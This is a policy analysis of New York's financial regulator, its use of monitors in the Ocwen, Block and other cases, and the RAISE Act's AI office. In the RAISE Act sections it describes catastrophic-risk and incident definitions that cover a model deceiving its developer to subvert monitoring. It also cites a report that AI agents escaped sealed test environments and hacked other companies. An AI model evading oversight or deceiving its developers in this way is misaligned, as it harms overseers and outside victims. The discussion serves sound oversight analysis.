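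DFS was much tougher on Ocwen, partly because it had already tried milder measures. A mortgage servicer grows mainly by buying servicing rights, which entitle it to collect the payments on a batch of loans in return for fees. Between the end of 2009 and the end of 2013, Ocwen went from servicing about 350,000 loans to 2.9 million, many of them to borrowers in difficulty. DFS had worried about this growth early on, and when Ocwen bought a competitor, Litton, in 2011, DFS made it sign an agreement to keep enough capacity to handle its loans properly.

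An examination in June 2012 found that Ocwen was violating the agreement. Ocwen signed its first consent order that December, but the monitor did not begin work until July 2013.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Pursuant to New York Banking Law § 44*, which Ocwen signed on 19 December 2014, reports that the monitor reviewed 478 New York loans on which Ocwen had foreclosed and found 1,358 violations of Ocwen's legal obligations, almost three per loan. For example, Ocwen had failed to confirm that it had the right to foreclose and had pursued foreclosure while the borrower's request for easier terms was still pending.

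The monitor traced many of the problems to Ocwen's computer systems, a patchwork inherited from the companies it had bought. A repair to one system often broke another. Staff and software used more than 8,400 codes to trigger steps such as sending a letter, and 50 of those codes all assigned a borrower a customer care representative.

The systems had also been backdating letters for years. When Ocwen refused to modify their loans, some borrowers had 30 days to appeal, but the refusal letters were dated more than 30 days before Ocwen mailed them, so the deadline had passed before they arrived. An employee reported the problem to the vice president of compliance. Ocwen ignored the problem for five months, until the employee raised it again, and still had not fully fixed it more than a year after discovering it.

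DFS and the monitor also found conflicts of interest. William Erbey, Ocwen's executive chairman, also chaired four related public companies, and his stakes in Ocwen and these companies were worth more than $1 billion. He owned about 15 percent of Ocwen and nearly twice that share of one of the four, Altisource Portfolio, which earned fees from Ocwen through dozens of subsidiaries. One subsidiary, an auction site, sometimes charged Ocwen more than it charged other customers, and Ocwen passed the cost on to borrowers and investors. Erbey had helped approve several deals that benefited Altisource. The monitor discovered that Ocwen's chief risk officer held the same job at Altisource and seemed not to see why this might be a problem.

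An examiner on a short visit would probably not have found all of this. The chief risk officer's second job was not much of a secret, but discovering it took someone who spent time at the company and had a reason to ask.

The 2014 order cost Ocwen $150 million. Of this, $50 million was for borrowers, including $10,000 for each New Yorker whose home Ocwen had foreclosed on since 2009. Erbey had to resign from all five companies by 16 January 2015, and Ocwen's managers could no longer share inside information with him. Ocwen also had to add two independent directors and stop sharing officers, employees and risk functions with the related companies.

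DFS replaced the first monitor with an "operations monitor" of its own choosing, who would work on site for two years, with a possible third. The first monitor would stay for at least three months after the order, so there was some continuity. The new monitor's powers went well beyond checking compliance:

- The board had to consult the monitor on its committees, and on whether to dismiss any senior managers.
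- The monitor decided which companies counted as related parties, and reviewed the fees they charged New York borrowers.
- Ocwen had to give the monitor immediate access to staff and records, including those overseas, and to information about business decisions it had not yet made.

The order also restricted Ocwen's growth. Ocwen could buy more servicing rights only with DFS's approval, and only after meeting benchmarks that the monitor would develop. The benchmarks had to cover record-keeping, letters to borrowers, fees and the process for taking on new loans. Ocwen had to show that it could handle both the new loans and the ones it already had.

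Like the dollar-clearing restrictions at Standard Chartered, this depended on a monitor's judgment, but it gave the company a little more protection. The monitor had to develop the benchmarks with "reasonable expedition", and DFS could not unreasonably withhold its approval. But Ocwen would have had trouble enforcing either requirement because, like Standard Chartered, it had given up outside review of its order.

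The restriction fitted the problem well because Ocwen had bought loans faster than it could learn to service them. The order stopped it from buying more until it had caught up. A fine would have left it free to keep growing, and perhaps given it more reason to grow so it could recover the money.

### Block and Cash App

The Block case resembles the Coinbase case in many ways. Block has been a licensed money transmitter in New York since 2013 and has held a BitLicense since June 2018. Its Cash App lets people send each other money and trade Bitcoin, and had about 54 million monthly active accounts in 2023. Two examinations, which covered periods up to September 2022, led to an investigation and then to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), which the superintendent approved on 10 April 2025.

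Block had about 18,000 unreviewed transaction alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. DFS blamed the increase partly on Block's failure to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate, and partly on new monitoring tools that produced more alerts. Under Block's procedures, an analyst had 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it to the authorities. The reports Block filed between February 2021 and September 2022 came an average of 129 days after the alert, and some took over a year.

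It was also easy to open accounts on Cash App. Block let people open restricted accounts without full proof of identity. It limited how much money each account could move, but people could open more than one. In one report to the authorities, Block named 91 people who held 16,811 accounts between them. In 2022 it discovered that 25 to 30 members of a Russian criminal network had opened 8,359 accounts with false information.

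DFS also objected to the thresholds Block had set in its software for screening Bitcoin payments. Block used an outside vendor's data on how much of a wallet's activity was connected to terrorism. Its system raised no alert until that share passed 1 percent, and did not automatically block a payment until the share passed 10 percent. Any payment to a wallet with any such connection is illegal, and Block had no risk analysis to justify thresholds above zero.

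Block paid DFS $40 million over anti-money-laundering failures at Cash App. PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures* quotes the Department's summary of the case: "Compliance functions must keep pace with company growth or expansion." Block had already agreed in January to pay federal and state regulators a total of $255 million over fraud protection and money laundering, according to American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering lapses* (2025).

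DFS chose Block's monitor for a term of twelve months from the signing of the order, and could extend that term. The monitor was to review the current compliance programmes, write a report with recommendations, and oversee the repairs. The monitor also had to test a sample of transactions to see whether Block had identified and reported the suspicious ones, and could access any others, with data going back to January 2021. This kind of test had exposed the faulty scenarios at Standard Chartered.

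Block's monitor started later in the course of the company's problems than Coinbase's did. The backlog had peaked around 2020, and by 2025 Block had spent heavily on clearing it, hired more compliance staff and limited the number of accounts a customer could open. The monitor's main job was therefore to check whether these changes worked. This was still useful, given what happened to Coinbase's cleared alerts, but it came too late to prevent much of the harm. The monitor's term ended in April 2026 unless DFS extended it.

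Neither Block nor Coinbase had to stop taking new customers, although DFS blamed rapid growth in both cases. One reason may be that Ocwen grew through a few large purchases, which DFS could approve or refuse one at a time, while an app gains customers continuously. A freeze would also have shut out ordinary people who wanted an account. DFS may also have thought that a freeze would come too late to help, because both companies had already done much of the repair work by the time they settled.

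DFS sometimes stops a virtual currency product. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos to stop issuing a stablecoin it made for Binance, the world's largest virtual currency exchange, because of unresolved problems with how Paxos oversaw Binance.

### Settlements since Block

Block's monitor seems to be the most recent that DFS has ordered, and at least two later settlements did not include one. The table compares them with three earlier cases. The Genesis terms come from ABA Banking Journal (2024).

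| Company | Order | Penalty | Other main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coinbase | January 2023 | $50 million | Existing monitor stays another year; $50 million of compliance spending |
| Genesis Global Trading | Early 2024 | $8 million | Surrenders its virtual currency licence |
| Block | April 2025 | $40 million | New monitor for a year |
| Paxos | August 2025 | $26.5 million | $22 million of compliance spending; the company reports on its own progress |
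| Swedbank | July 2026 | $50 million | Full cooperation with DFS |

The Paxos case looked like a good candidate for a monitor. Paxos had promised in its 2020 letter agreement to check Binance's compliance. For a long time it accepted Binance's assurance that American customers were kept off the main exchange, after reviewing little more than Binance's written policies. After a press report in October 2020 contradicted Binance, two Paxos employees with old Binance accounts logged in from New York and found that they could trade. Paxos also checked its own customers poorly, accepting eleven businesses from the same small strip mall in Florida without noticing the connection.

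Yet DFS asked Paxos only for written progress reports, every six months for three years, probably because most of the work was done. Paxos had hired a consultant in January 2023 to review several years of activity, shared the results with DFS and ended its relationship with Binance. A spokesperson told American Banker, in *Paxos fined $48.5M over AML and Binance oversight failures*, that the problems were historical and the company had since fully remedied them. DFS gave substantial weight to Paxos's cooperation. Even so, the Department will be relying on a company's account of its own progress, which can go wrong, as it did when Coinbase reported in April 2022 that its backlog was gone.

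In 2016 and 2018, DFS asked Swedbank, a Swedish bank with a New York branch, about its links to the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, a large leak of offshore financial records. According to Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026), the bank answered the first request only for its New York branch. For the second, its lawyers promised a global search, but the bank left out its Baltic subsidiaries without telling DFS, although staff had already found matches there. Haynes Boone's *New York DFS's $50 Million Swedbank Settlement* (2026) stresses that the penalty was for withholding this information, and that DFS did not settle whether the bank's money-laundering controls had been adequate. Without a finding about the controls, a monitor would have had less to test.

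Adrienne Harris, the superintendent who had approved the Coinbase, Block and Paxos settlements, left in October 2025, between these two orders, and Kaitlin Asrow became acting superintendent (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two cases are too few to show that DFS has become more reluctant to use monitors, and Harris decided one of them. DFS seems to have done without a monitor when the company had finished most of its repairs or the case was about past dishonesty, and to have used one when it wanted someone to check that repairs were working.

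## What the RAISE Act gives the Department's AI office

Unlike Coinbase, an AI developer needs no licence from DFS, so DIGIT has to start from what the RAISE Act gives it. The final version of the Act, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 (Senate bill S8828), replaced one that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed about three months earlier. It refers to DIGIT only as an "office" within DFS that reports to the superintendent and implements the Act.

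The office mostly receives reports. It can also register developers, charge them for its costs and make rules, but it cannot penalise a developer for breaking its safety commitments. The state attorney general has that power.

### What developers must publish and report

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Under section 1421, each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes in detail how it handles ten matters. They include:

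- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies, depending on the results
- its use of outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

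The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

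The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and violates the Act if it does not follow them. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore drop a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publicly explains why.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers, which meet the computing threshold but not the revenue one, must report basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years and, where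 they can do so safely, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Developers send the office two kinds of report. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts.

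The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

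By September 2026, several developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). If nobody was hurt, a developer would probably have to report a break-in like this only if the agents had deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer apparently would not have to report it.

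### The office's express powers

The office's powers are in sections 1422, 1428 and 1429.

| Section | What the office can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1422 | Receive and review incident reports from developers and the public | The form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use |
| 1422 | Receive summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The developer writes the summary |
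| 1422 | Pass reports to other government bodies | It must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| 1422 | Accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's | The federal rule must be substantially equivalent or stricter |
| 1422 | Publish an annual report from 2028 and recommend changes to the Act | Incident information must be anonymous and aggregated |
| 1428 | Prescribe the form and contents of a disclosure statement | Applies only to large frontier developers |
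| 1428 | Fine a developer $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing | Only for a missing statement or uncorrected false information in one |
| 1429 | Make rules to implement the Act, and consider additional reporting or publication requirements | Extra requirements must serve safety and transparency |

The annual report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, and the Act does not require the office to publish it. Section 1428 also lets the Department charge large frontier developers pro rata shares of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, much as banks pay for their own supervision. The Act does not cap the total or say how to calculate the shares. If only a few companies register, each could pay for a noticeable part of the office.

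The disclosure statement is the part of the Act that most resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, at least five percent of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

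The Act does not let the office reject a developer because its models are dangerous or its managers are unfit. The office also cannot withdraw a statement after a developer breaks its framework. A company that fills in the form truthfully and pays its share has met the requirement.

A company that does not file faces a fine of $365,000 for a full year, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that the Act counts as large. Even the lowest ceiling for a bank under section 44 of the Banking Law is five times as high. The ban on operating without a statement would matter much more than the fine if somebody could enforce it by stopping a company's work, but the Act does not provide a way to do that. (The clause on fines also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.)

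One of the contacts in the disclosure statement is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office. This implies that the office can ask questions, but the Act does not expressly require the developer to answer them.

The office keeps much of what it receives confidential. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the office must restrict the internal-use reports to authorised staff. These confidentiality rules are weaker than those for bank examinations, because the RAISE Act does not protect the reports from subpoena or stop a developer from publishing its own.

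The office may also share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that the office could send them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is one practical benefit of putting the office inside a financial regulator.

### The attorney general's share of the work

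Under section 1427, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. There are four grounds:

- failing to publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
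- failing to comply with its own framework

A developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Section 1427 provides no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. The attorney general would have to use another law to penalise them.

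Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside test before the company uses a new model widely in its own research. The company is in a hurry and skips the test, and its next summary to the office describes the assessments it did carry out without mentioning the one it skipped. Somebody at the office compares the summary with the framework, notices the gap and writes to the company's contact, who gives a vague reply. The office cannot fine the company under section 1428, because the company's disclosure statement is accurate. It can send the summary to the attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million if this is the company's first violation.

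With a bank, DFS could send in examiners, bring the charge, hold the hearing and set the penalty itself. Companies have reason to dislike one agency having so much power, and the RAISE Act is fairer in that a court decides whether the developer broke its promise. But DIGIT also has much less bargaining power, because under the RAISE Act alone it has no licence it can threaten to revoke, and the attorney general pursues the larger penalties.

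### What the Act leaves out

The Act gives the office no power to examine a developer's books, systems or staff, enter its premises or issue subpoenas. It creates no licence that the office can refuse or revoke. It also does not provide for an outside monitor, whether by order or by settlement. DFS has some investigative powers under other statutes, but whether they apply to AI developers is a separate question.

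The Act comes closest to requiring outside checks in its provisions on third parties. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each transparency report must state the extent of their involvement. But the Act sets no minimum for that involvement and does not require the evaluators to be independent of the developer. It also does not let the office choose the evaluators or see their full reports.

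A developer must keep the unredacted information behind its published documents for five years, but the Act does not entitle the office or the attorney general to see it. A court would presumably order the developer to produce it in a lawsuit, though the attorney general would first need to know enough to sue.

So almost everything the office learns under the Act will come from developers' own accounts. These can be useful, since lying in them is a violation and someone at the company has to put their work in writing. But they can mislead, as Coinbase's report on its alert backlog did, and the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to order the kind of audit that exposed the problem there.

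The law firm Jones Walker points out that California gave the equivalent job to its Office of Emergency Services, whereas DFS has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. DFS earned that reputation largely with companies it licenses, but the reputation may still help a little, because a developer that knows DFS's history might answer DIGIT's questions more carefully than the Act requires.

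### How the bill lost its audit

The first version of the Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter in some ways. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025. It would have required each large developer to hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any violations, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report and show the attorney general the full version on request.

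This auditor would have been closer to an independent consultant than to a DFS monitor, because the developer would have chosen the firm without needing a state agency's approval. Deloitte's work for Standard Chartered shows how that can go wrong. The bill required the auditor to follow best practices and the lead auditor to sign the results, but it had no independence rules comparable to those DFS wrote after the Deloitte case.

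The first version also made the auditor's job easier. Each developer's safety and security protocol, which later became the frontier AI framework, had to state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a named test before release far more easily than whether it took "appropriate" care.

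The sponsors amended the bill on 3 and 9 June, and both houses passed it on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's legislative history. The version that passed, Senate bill 6953-B, has no audit duty and no requirement that a third party be able to check the protocol. The sponsors therefore removed the audit duty in the early June amendments, six months before the governor acted on the bill. The version that passed also no longer had the protections for employees who report dangers.

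Summaries of the Act can be wrong on such points. Jones Walker's, for example, includes a ban on retaliation against employees, which was in the first version of the bill but not in the bill that passed or the final law.

| | First version, March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
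| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | The office in DFS |
| State access to the full safety document | Attorney general, on request | Both agencies, on request, except where federal law requires redactions | No express right |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $1 million |
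| Highest penalty for a later violation | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Regular summaries on internal use | No | No | Every three months by default |
| Registration and a charge for the state's costs | No | No | Yes |

The change from percentages to fixed sums lowered the ceiling most for the biggest developers. The March and June ceilings were the same for a company that had spent $200 million on computing. For one that had spent $2 billion, the ceiling for a first violation fell from $100 million in March to $10 million in June, and then to $1 million in the final law.

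The bill reached Governor Hochul on 9 December 2025, and she signed it ten days later. But in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the law firm Davis Polk describes their passage as a condition of her approval. New York governors commonly sign bills under this arrangement, and the legislature then passes a "chapter amendment" to rewrite parts of the law.

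At the time, outsiders did not know how far the changes would go. DLA Piper (2025) expected the deployment ban to disappear but was unsure about a separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. The final law dropped both, repealing the whole article and replacing it with a text much closer to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A developer must now apply whatever safeguards it promises in its own framework. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the differences between states' rules.

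Hochul's complaint about specificity had some merit. The June bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, so a developer would have had to guess how a court would interpret those terms. But even a vague ban would have let the attorney general challenge a dangerous release directly. Under the final law, a developer can release a dangerous model without violating the Act if its framework allows the release and it publishes honest reports.

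The same changes brought DFS into the Act. The June bill did not mention the Department, and it had no registration requirement, no charge for costs and no rule-making power. The final law also requires developers to report regularly on their internal use of models, which the June bill did not. But it drops the June bill's ban, which had covered a developer's own use of a model, except for development and testing.

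Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment considerably weakened the attorney general's powers but created a specialised office with permanent funding. That office can recommend changes to the law each year, which could matter more in the long run than the size of the first fines.

### The office before the Act takes effect

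Hochul announced DIGIT in early 2026 as part of a set of AI proposals. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes it as an office to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws, so it may later oversee laws other than the RAISE Act.

On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, its deputy director Marc Gilman, who will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. This background suits an office that will spend much of its time comparing documents with what companies do. The office will also need people who can judge the quality of model tests, but DFS does not appear to have said yet how many it plans to hire, or published a staff number for DIGIT.

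Registration opened in November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state will then have a specialised team to sue over the reports as well as one to receive them. The Act requires the office to consider passing reports to the attorney general, but sets no procedure or deadline for doing so.

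The attorney general can also get information from technology workers. In September, James's office publicised a portal where they can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. An employee's tip could reveal a skipped test that does not appear in any summary. The first version of the bill would have protected the people most likely to send such tips, but they now have to rely on whatever protection other laws provide.

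New York is also building some technical capacity outside DFS. On 10 November Hochul announced the opening of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a state facility that will test frontier systems independently, do research and train safety experts. Its initial funding is a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can produce dangerous results or are open to manipulation, among other questions. *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026) also lists privacy.

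The centre could advise DIGIT on whether a framework makes technical sense. It can also test models that anyone can use. But the RAISE Act gives it no right to access unreleased models or developers' internal records, so it will need the developers' cooperation for those.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules under section 1429 by early December, less than a month before the Act takes effect. Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This would restore and strengthen the audit duty that the legislature dropped in June 2025.

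## Whether the office could examine developers or install a monitor under present law

Under present law, DIGIT probably cannot examine an AI developer the way DFS examines a bank. It could perhaps use subpoenas to check what a developer writes in its disclosure statement, and it could install a monitor at a developer that agreed to it. To do more, it might turn to the superintendent's general powers, new rules under the RAISE Act, a settlement, or the financial licences and bank contracts that some developers will want. No court has ruled on using any of these approaches with an AI developer.

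### Investigations and subpoenas

The superintendent's general powers come from the Financial Services Law, the 2011 statute that created DFS. The New York State Senate's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 301* first lists the powers conferred by that statute, the Banking Law, the Insurance Law "or any other law of this state". The RAISE Act counts as another law because it is part of the General Business Law. But the clause includes only powers that the other law confers, and the RAISE Act confers no power to examine or investigate. Section 301 also lets the superintendent investigate matters that affect consumers of financial products and services, but this does not cover whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

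The subpoena power is more promising. Section 306, in the New York State Senate's *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, lets anyone the superintendent authorises "to conduct a hearing or investigation" summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents. Ignoring the subpoena without just cause is a misdemeanour. The section does not say that the hearing must concern finance, whereas the New York State Senate's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 38* ties subpoenas to the superintendent's duties and powers under the Banking Law. Two other clauses of section 306 apply only to people subject to the financial statutes, which suggests that the legislature deliberately left that limit out of the main clause.

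The office can use a subpoena only for a hearing or an investigation. The RAISE Act requires it to hold a hearing before it can fine a developer for a missing or false disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 305* allows a hearing under "any other law" to be held before the superintendent or a designated DFS employee, unless that law provides otherwise. The office therefore seems able to call a hearing on whether a disclosure statement is false and subpoena the records that would show whether it is.

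The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) provides that references to other state laws normally include later amendments, and the legislature enacted the RAISE Act by amending the General Business Law. This would help answer a developer, who might object that the legislature did not have AI companies in mind when it passed the 2011 statute. The scope of the hearing is a bigger problem for the office. If the statement contains only names, addresses and owners, the office can subpoena records only about those details.

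To ask about safety tests, DFS would want to investigate compliance with the rest of the RAISE Act. Its best legal support is the New York State Senate's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404*. The superintendent may investigate if the Department's financial frauds and consumer protection unit reasonably suspects misconduct under the financial statutes or "other laws pursuant to which the superintendent has investigatory or enforcement powers". DFS could argue that the RAISE Act is one of these laws, because an office that reports to the superintendent can levy fines under it. DFS could then investigate a developer suspected of ignoring its own framework.

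This argument is weaker than the one about hearings. The Act gives its narrow fining power to the office rather than the superintendent, and leaves all other enforcement to the attorney general. A judge would probably wonder why the legislature divided enforcement this way if it also wanted a financial fraud unit to investigate violations of the whole Act. The New York State Senate's *Declaration of policy* (2014) describes the superintendent's job as supervising financial products and services and the people who provide them. DFS could still help the attorney general, who would be in charge of the case, because section 404 preserves its ability to assist other bodies' investigations.

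Even if DFS won all of these arguments, it could investigate developers but not examine them. Section 404 requires reasonable suspicion, which an examiner doesn't need to examine a bank. This difference mattered at Standard Chartered, where the monitor found faulty detection scenarios that DFS had apparently not suspected.

DFS would also struggle to get an injunction against a developer. The New York State Senate's *Injunction to restrain violation of this chapter* lets the superintendent ask a court to restrain violations of the financial services, insurance and banking laws. It does not mention the General Business Law, so DFS could not use it against a developer that operates without the disclosure statement that law requires.

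### The Facebook and Twitter investigations

DFS has investigated large technology companies before, though it had no clear power to make them change. In July 2020 hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department and got four of them to give up their log-in details. The hackers took over the accounts of politicians, celebrities and several virtual currency companies that DFS regulates, and stole more than $118,000 in bitcoin. Governor Andrew Cuomo told DFS to investigate.

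Three months later, DFS published a report finding that Twitter had no chief information security officer and lacked protections that DFS's cybersecurity regulation requires (Cooley 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*). DFS was measuring Twitter against rules it applies to financial companies. DFS then proposed that a new council designate some social media companies as "systemically important" and that an expert agency supervise them.

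DFS described a "regulatory vacuum" but did not say that it could fill it under existing law. Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) concluded that the proposal would appear to require legislation.

The Facebook investigation began in 2019, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that apps were sending the company data such as users' weight and menstrual cycles. PYMNTS's *NY Regulator Wants Facebook's Info On Data Sharing* describes letters in which the Department asked Facebook about every company that had sent it user data in the previous three years. The Department did not threaten penalties in the letters, but it mentioned a licence that Facebook held for its payments business.

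The licence had little to do with DFS's investigation of Facebook. According to Hinshaw's *New York DFS Issues Report Detailing Findings From Its Investigation of Facebook* (2021), DFS found that the licensed subsidiary, Facebook Payments, "had no involvement in the privacy issues examined". The parent company agreed to cooperate fully, so nobody had to decide whether DFS had jurisdiction over it.

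Facebook cooperated and gave DFS a good deal of information. It admitted that many developers had sent it sensitive data against Facebook's policies, and it built a tool to screen out health data. But DFS complained that the company did not "engage fully" with other proposed remedies. DFS also wanted Facebook to disclose in detail which sensitive data it had collected, and called on federal regulators to compel the disclosure.

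Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Data-Sharing Probe Shows New York Finance Agency's Flex* (2021) took the case as a sign of how the Department can use its powers against technology companies. That seems partly right, because Facebook answered questions it might have refused. DIGIT could send similar letters to an AI developer after an incident, and the developer might well cooperate to avoid seeming to hide something. But the developer would decide when to stop cooperating, whereas examiners at a bank would insist on continuing.

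### New rules under section 1429

DFS might instead adopt a rule giving itself the power to examine developers, as it did for virtual currency companies. It would have to base that rule on section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which authorises rules to implement the Act "as needed". The section also says the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. Its non-exhaustive examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

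DFS has a history of interpreting general provisions broadly. After the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit reporting agency, it issued *Registration Requirements & Prohibited Practices for Credit Reporting Agencies* under many of the same general provisions it had cited for its *Virtual Currencies* regulation.

Both rules depend on a connection to finance, though. The New York State Senate's *Regulations by superintendent* lets the superintendent make rules "involving financial products and services". A virtual currency exchange and a credit report fit that description much better than a frontier model does. The office would have to rely on section 1429 alone for most of what an AI developer does.

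The virtual currency rule has never been fully tested in court. Theo Chino, who wanted to run a bitcoin business, sued DFS in Manhattan, arguing that the rule violated the separation of powers. Lippes Mathias' *BitLicense Challenge Dead in the Water* (2018) reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2017 because Chino lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The dismissal therefore did not establish that DFS had the power it claimed.

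The legislature later made that rule easier to defend in court. In 2022, it required DFS to charge virtual currency companies for the cost of regulating them, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*. A judge would now find it harder to say that the legislature had never approved of the regime. A 2023–24 bill, the New York State Senate's *NY S02641*, would have gone further for consumer reporting agencies by putting an express licence requirement and examination power in the statute. One reason to propose such a bill is to remove doubt about whether DFS can do these things by rule.

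### The Boreali test

New York courts decide such disputes with a test from *Boreali v. Axelrod*, which the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided in 1987. The state's Public Health Council had restricted smoking in many indoor places under a statute that let it deal with matters affecting public health. The court struck down the restrictions because four circumstances together suggested that the council was making policy instead of carrying it out:

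- The council had weighed health against economic and social concerns, and had made exceptions for businesses such as bars.
- It had written a complete set of rules with almost no guidance from the legislature.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried to agree on a law about smoking in public places and failed.
- The council had not needed any special expertise to write the rules.

The court does not require an agency to pass every one of these tests. It used them again in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks, but in 2022 it upheld a DFS rule that insurance agents must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend life insurance or annuities. The 2022 decision only modestly supports a rule about AI developers, because a lower court had struck down the insurance rule mainly for vagueness, and because insurance agents are licensees whom DFS has supervised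 from the start.

Under this test, the office's chances depend on how far the rule goes beyond reporting.

| Possible rule | Connection to section 1429 | Would it probably survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the office the framework | Section 1429 names this | Yes |
| Explain the causes of an incident and the repairs | Section 1429 names information after an incident | Yes |
| Send the full reports of outside evaluators | An additional reporting requirement | Probably, after a fight over trade secrets |
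| Hire an auditor every year and send the audit to the office | A report, but the developer must first buy an audit | Doubtful |
| Admit DFS examiners or a monitor | Access to the company, which is neither reporting nor publication | Almost certainly not |

One argument for the audit rule is that the legislature expressly invited requirements beyond those in the Act, whereas the health council had only a general mandate. An audit would also build on the Act's existing requirement that developers describe how they use third parties. The office could also argue that deciding how to check technical documents takes expertise, which is why the legislature created a specialised office.

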